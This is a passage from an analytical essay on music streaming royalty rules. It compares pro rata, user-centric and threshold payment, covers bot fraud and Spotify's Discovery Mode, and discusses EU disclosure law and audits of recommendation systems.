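Gierens proposes paying less for programmed plays than for active ones. If 40% of plays are programmed and each counts for a fraction w of an active play, the rate for active plays is multiplied by 1/(0.6 + 0.4w). The rate rises by 25% when w is one half and by 67% when programmed plays earn nothing, which is the largest increase Gierens reports. The platform's choices then affect income less, but promotion also becomes less useful to the artists who need it. With w at one half, an artist whose plays are 80% programmed loses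 a quarter of her income, while a star whose plays are 20% programmed gains an eighth.

### Recalculating payments on real data

France's national music centre (CNM) had Deezer recalculate its 2019 payments, using data on about 2.5 million users a month. According to CNM's *Music streaming* (2021), user-centric payment would have cut the income of the ten most-played artists by 17.2%. Artists outside the top 10,000 would have earned 5.2% more, but this averaged less than €10 a year each. Rap would have lost 21% and hip-hop 19%, while rock would have gained 13% and classical music 24%. The share of royalties directed by heavy listeners, who made up 31% of users, would have fallen from 69% under pro rata payment to 31%.

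Some of the changes would disappoint supporters of user-centric payment. Recordings more than 18 months old gained 6.6%, French productions lost 1.8%, and the share of the five largest distributors rose from 87.8% to 88.5%. A rule can therefore help both little-known artists and the biggest companies, since those companies hold much of the older music that gains.

In *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024) simulated both alternatives on 890 million streams by 154,505 users. User-centric payment again shifted money away from rap and hip-hop, superstars and new releases. Artist-centric payment, which is meant to raise professional artists' income, did not do so significantly, probably because most plays already go to artists who pass the threshold. If 95% of plays count double, those artists' total income rises by only 2.6%, because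 nearly all the plays sharing the fixed pool of money get the same boost.

Meyn and colleagues estimated from data on 3,326 people that user-centric payment at Spotify would move nearly €170 million a year, mostly from mainstream to niche genres. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) cites this estimate.

*Changing streaming’s royalty model will unlock a new music economy*, by the consultancy MIDiA Research, examines fan-powered royalties, a form of user-centric payment. It reports that for artists who earned more under this model, superfans were 2% of the audience but provided 42% of the income. Because the figure covers only those artists, it is weak evidence about artists in general.

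The companies' interests also influence this debate. Before the French study, Deezer had concluded from its own data that user-centric payment would help niche genres and domestic artists, and Spotify had concluded that it would hurt independent labels and French artists. Deezer told CNM that four part-time engineers could switch to the new system in six months, while Spotify expected its operating costs to rise by 2 to 3%.

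These recalculations hold listening constant, but a real change would give artists and services reasons to seek out different listeners. The data also come from before generated music arrived in bulk. CNM could not measure the effect on fraud, because services remove fake streams before they calculate royalties.

### The principle that divides the two main rules

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero treat a payment rule as scoring each artist's popularity and paying in proportion to the scores. Under both pro rata and user-centric scoring, an artist's scores from two separate groups of listeners add up to the artist's score from both groups together, and an artist whom every listener plays twice as often as another gets twice the score.

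The two rules differ in a third principle. Among rules with the first two properties, only pro rata ensures that two listeners who play an artist equally often affect her score equally, and only user-centric gives every listener the same total influence. No such rule can do both, so in the example, Ana and Ben cannot have equal influence overall while each of Ana's plays counts as much as each of Ben's.

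Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero prefer the user-centric rule, partly because they think an artist should receive at least the money paid by subscribers who play nobody else. In an example from their 2025 paper, three listeners contribute 1 each. One plays the first artist 100 times, one plays the second artist ten times, and one plays the first artist ten times and the second 20 times. Pro rata payment gives the second artist 0.64, less than her exclusive fan paid in, while user-centric payment gives her 1.67. She and that fan would do better to leave a pro rata service together, since they would then have at least 1 to divide.

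Other economists defend pro rata payment. Alaei and colleagues, whose work Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero discuss, found that both artists and the platform can prefer it, particularly when heavy listeners love an artist the service needs to keep. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) also favours it, based on principles about how payments should change when streaming numbers change.

The axioms make the disagreement precise but don't settle it, because each principle seems fair on its own. Generated music somewhat strengthens the case for giving each listener equal influence. Suppliers can most easily add plays that nobody particularly wanted when music is on in the background, and pro rata payment funds those plays partly from the subscriptions of people who never heard them.

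### Thresholds and unpaid tracks

Spotify's threshold removes many tracks but little money from the royalty calculation. MIDiA Research's *How to make artist centric artist centric* estimates that redistributing the royalties of artists with fewer than 1,000 streams to everyone above that level would raise their income by about 1%. Giving the same money only to artists who earn between $100 and $1,000 would raise their income by almost a third, so the choice of who receives the money matters more than the threshold itself.

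With a threshold for each track, artists with the same total plays can also earn different amounts. At $4 per thousand plays, a singer with 9,000 plays of one song earns $36, while another with 900 plays of each of ten songs earns nothing. An uploader with a million bot plays can still get paid by spreading them over 1,000 tracks instead of 10,000.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero add that unpaid artists may still bring in subscribers. If two fans provide all of an artist's 800 streams and play nobody else, the service could lose both subscriptions when she leaves. They suggest a threshold for each listener instead, so that a listener's plays of an artist count only once they reach a certain number. That protects artists with a few devoted fans but would badly hurt newcomers, because the trial plays a recommender provides would often not count. An artist whom 800 people each tried once would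 get nothing.

Tidal pays no royalties on music that is almost completely generated. This removes the reason to run bots on tracks that Tidal identifies, while people can still listen to the music. Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026), a law firm's article, argues more generally for separating the right to upload from the right to equal payment. But the policy is harsh on someone who wrote the words and melody herself and has real listeners. It also gives uploaders another reason to hide their use of AI.

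How such a policy affects the ranking depends on who gets the unpaid money. In the example, removing G's plays from the calculation sends G's $8.40 to A and B. If the service kept the $8.40 instead, its share of the two subscriptions would rise from $6 to $14.40, and it would have a strong reason to recommend the tracks it refused to pay for. A service that stops paying for generated music should therefore commit to leaving the money in the pool.

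### Bots and split profiles

Under pro rata payment, a bot can earn its owner more than its subscription costs. Suppose the average subscriber to a large service plays 500 tracks a month and adds $7 to the pool, so each play is worth 1.4 cents. A bot account that plays its owner's tracks 10,000 times a month earns about $140 for a $10 subscription. Under user-centric payment, it can earn at most $7. With Deezer's limit of 1,000 plays, it would earn about $14, before any boosts.

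Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran such a scheme with hundreds of thousands of generated songs and more than a thousand bot accounts. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and he pleaded guilty in 2026. According to Venable, the scheme brought in over $8 million.

Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, prove which rules make manipulation unprofitable:

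| Payment rule | Resists paid bots | Resists bribed subscribers | Resists profile splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | No | No | Yes |
| User-centric | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal shares for every artist a listener played | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scaled user-centric | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under pro rata payment, creators gain nothing by splitting their tracks among several profiles, because ten profiles with 100 plays each earn the same as one with 1,000. If each listener's money is instead divided equally among the profiles she plays, a listener who plays creators A and G gives each of them half. But if G divides the same tracks among nine profiles and she plays them all, G gets nine-tenths.

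Under the scaled rule, which the researchers devised, the service takes a larger cut from light listeners and a smaller one from heavy listeners, then divides the rest as in user-centric payment. Ana would contribute her full $10 and Ben $4, giving A $4.13, B $3.20 and G $6.67. A bot still cannot direct more money than it pays in. On a dataset of 27 billion plays, this rule paid artists more evenly per stream than the other two that resist bots. Ghosh and colleagues prove that some inequality is unavoidable, because any rule that keeps differences in pay per stream within a fixed limit leaves room for bots and bribery.

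That analysis does not cover Deezer's scheme, which doubles the weight of an artist's plays once the artist has enough listeners. This threshold discourages splitting, because a supplier who divides 900 listeners evenly among three profiles loses the boost on all of them. However, three singers with 300 different listeners each could get the boost by releasing their music under one name, so the scheme rewards merging.

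In *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, Yu (2026) defends pro rata payment, arguing that services delete many fake streams and that additional fakes reduce the value of every stream. If a bot costs $15 a month in total and the other figures stay the same, fraud is profitable only when a fake account can make more than about 1,070 plays without being caught. Yu proves that even above that level, fake streams cannot grow without limit.

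The limit can still be very high. If each bot can play 2,000 tracks undetected, there can be up to 1.6 fake streams for every real one under Yu's formula, and at 10,000 tracks there can be up to 15.6. The safety of pro rata payment therefore depends on how well the service detects bots. But Ana plays 900 tracks a month and other real people play many more, so strict detection can mistake real listeners for bots.

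Yu also argues that Spotify's threshold may backfire. A low threshold changes nothing, because cheats already exceed it. A slightly higher one leads them to buy just enough extra streams to qualify, which leaves every artist worse off. Here Yu treats each track as a separate artist and does not cover high thresholds. Yu proposes paying part of the money pro rata and the rest user-centrically. For this to work against bots with 2,000 undetected plays, the pro rata part would have to be 38% or less.

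User-centric payment protects against bots only when fraudsters pay for the bots' subscriptions. CNM warns that fraudsters could switch to inactive accounts and unused places on family plans. Someone who broke into an inactive account could direct its whole contribution to one artist with a single play.

### When cheaper music gets promoted

A service can profit by promoting music from suppliers who accept lower payments. In Discovery Mode, for example, Spotify takes a 30% commission on the royalties that a chosen recording earns in the parts of the app where the mode operates.

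An artist who joins earns 30% less per play there, so she needs 43% more plays to break even (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). Suppose ten singers get 1,000 plays each. If one joins and rises to 1,500, she earns 5% more, because 1,500 plays at the reduced rate pay as much as 1,050 at the full rate. If all ten join and compete for the same 10,000 plays, each gets 1,000 again and earns 30% less than before. Any singer who then left would lose plays to the other nine. Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, members of the US House of Representatives, raised the risk of such a race to the bottom in a letter to Spotify in June 2021.

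The commission also gives Spotify a reason to accept slightly worse recommendations. At $4 per thousand plays, the commission is worth $1.20. If listeners would finish 580 of 1,000 plays of the discounted song and 600 of a full-price one, Spotify gains by promoting the discounted song unless each of the 20 lost finished plays costs it more than 6 cents in later revenue. Spotify replies that the mode has no upfront fee and guarantees no plays, and that it stops recommending songs listeners don't enjoy. This partly answers the worry about listeners, but not the worry that artists must give up income just to keep their place.

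In November 2025 a subscriber filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York, alleging that Discovery Mode is a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying broadcasters to play records. Spotify called the complaint nonsense and said it misdescribed how the mode works. The allegation is about what listeners knew, so even a complete victory for Spotify would not settle how much the commission changes the ranking.

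Commissioned background music raises the same problem with less disclosure. In her book *Mood Machine* (2025), the journalist Liz Pelly describes a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content, in which production companies supplied music on terms that gave Spotify a better margin. She reports that by 2023 more than 150 playlists for activities such as concentrating and dining consisted almost entirely of this music. Musicians recorded it for a flat fee, often under invented names. In 2022 the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* traced more than 500 artist names to about 20 songwriters. Spotify has denied creating fake artists, and it told Pelly that it did not encourage its editors to add these tracks.

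People made this music, so a rule against generated tracks would not have applied to it. The risk comes from the discounted price the service pays for music. In the example with Ana and Ben, G earns $8.40 under pro rata payment. If G accepted half of that and the service's other contracts let the service keep the difference, its margin on the two subscriptions would rise from $6 to $10.20. The owner of a generator can offer such a discount more easily because it has hardly any costs to recover.

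Some evidence counts against a general suspicion of platforms. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero cite research by Aguiar and colleagues that found concerns about bias towards the major labels largely unfounded. But that research compared types of label rather than cheap and expensive music.

### Licensed remixes and covers

In May 2026, Spotify and Universal Music Group announced a paid tool that will let Premium subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs. Artists and songwriters who choose to take part receive credit and payment. Kołodziej (2026) objects in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion While Monetizing Another?* that the tool will probably favour songs that are already popular, and that Spotify is making money from one distortion of the market while fighting another.

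Consent and payment answer the main complaint about generators that trained on recordings without permission, but they don't remove the new conflict of interest. If Spotify sells the remix tool for a monthly fee, each remix it recommends also advertises the tool, which gives Spotify a reason to favor remixes over ordinary recordings. That incentive is weak if remixes stay in their makers' private libraries, but much stronger if they can enter other people's playlists and displace recordings by musicians who have no part in the deal.

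The payment terms also matter. If a remix takes 100 plays from a folk singer and the royalties go to the star whose song the subscriber remixed, the folk singer is worse off even though every play paid a human artist. Spotify could address this by publishing how many recommended plays go to the remix tool's output and by ranking that output by the same rules as other generated music.

### What disclosure rules reveal

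European law requires some platforms to explain their rankings. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must state in their terms the main factors behind their recommendations, why some factors matter more than others, and any options users have to change them. The platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, requires platforms to give similar information to the businesses that sell through them. This includes information about payments that can improve a ranking, the requirement most relevant to Discovery Mode. Neither law requires a company to publish its algorithm or its exact weights.

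Neither law fits music streaming well. The Digital Services Act's ranking rules cover services that store and publish what users supply, and the platform-to-business regulation covers services that help businesses deal directly with consumers. A streaming company mostly licenses its catalogue and sells the subscription itself, so it can argue that parts of its business fall outside both laws. The European Commission also proposed repealing the platform-to-business regulation in November 2025.

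A platform can comply fully with disclosure rules and still reveal little. Spotify says that the cost of content may influence its recommendations. An artist can learn from this that a commercial factor exists, but not whether it changes one recommendation in a thousand or one in five.

The Digital Services Act generally requires a host that demotes content for breaking its rules to give the uploader its reasons. This should help a musician whose work a detector has mistaken for generated music, if the law treats her or her distributor as the uploader. The requirement does not apply when music ranks low for other reasons.

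Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generators to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. A streaming service could read these marks and rely less on its own detector. But the marks may not survive editing, and the marking duty does not require an explanation of why a recommender chose a track or what the service paid for it.

### What audits and explanations could add

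Outsiders can use test accounts to show that a playlist is full of unknown names or dominated by hits, but they can't tell whether the platform chose the songs for predicted satisfaction or for price, because the contracts are private.

An auditor with access to the ranking system could test this by running the same requests with and without the commercial factors. Suppose that, of every 100 slots, discounted songs get 30 with those factors and 22 without them, and that listeners are predicted to finish 71 songs with the factors and 72 without them. The company's interest would then give discounted songs eight more slots and reduce predicted finished plays by one. The real influence could be larger, because the model has also learned from months of plays that resulted from earlier promotion, and switching the factors off for a day does not undo that.

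The Digital Services Act provides for yearly independent audits and access for researchers, but only at platforms the Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). At the end of 2025, YouTube had this designation and Spotify did not. For most music services, a serious audit would therefore depend on the company's consent or on its contracts with labels. Labels have the bargaining power to demand an audit, but their interests sometimes differ from those of their artists.

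Platforms could also explain their recommendations to artists. Varasteh and Burke propose telling suppliers why few people saw their work, using a simpler model that imitates the recommender's overall behaviour. The right explanation depends on the algorithm. In their tests on music data, popularity accounted for 70% of one recommender's predicted exposure and almost none of another's, which relied on similar songs and similar listeners. Telling a musician that she needs more plays would be bad advice on the second system.

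The researchers call their explanations diagnostic because suppliers can change few of the causes. Still, an artist who knows the cause could avoid rewriting good songs for an algorithm that hardly responds to how they sound. But the service can change how much popularity counts, so the same explanation shows where its own choices matter.

The method is weakest for artists with no exposure, who most need it. Four of its measures describe the listeners who received a song, such as how many songs they had played, and the researchers set these measures to zero if nobody received it. The zeros therefore partly reveal the answer the model is meant to predict, which may make its accuracy look better than it is. The researchers reply that they want to describe exposure, not predict what would change it, but artists with no exposure would still learn little from these zeros.

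Varasteh and Burke tested research models, which contain no commissions or discounts, and have not yet tried the explanations on artists. A streaming service could add Discovery Mode status and royalty rate to the list of possible causes. If those factors explained much of the difference in exposure between songs, artists would learn how much exposure they had lost by refusing the discount. But the service would have to supply the data, and an explanation that left out the discount could closely match the service's rankings and still give artists the wrong reason for them.
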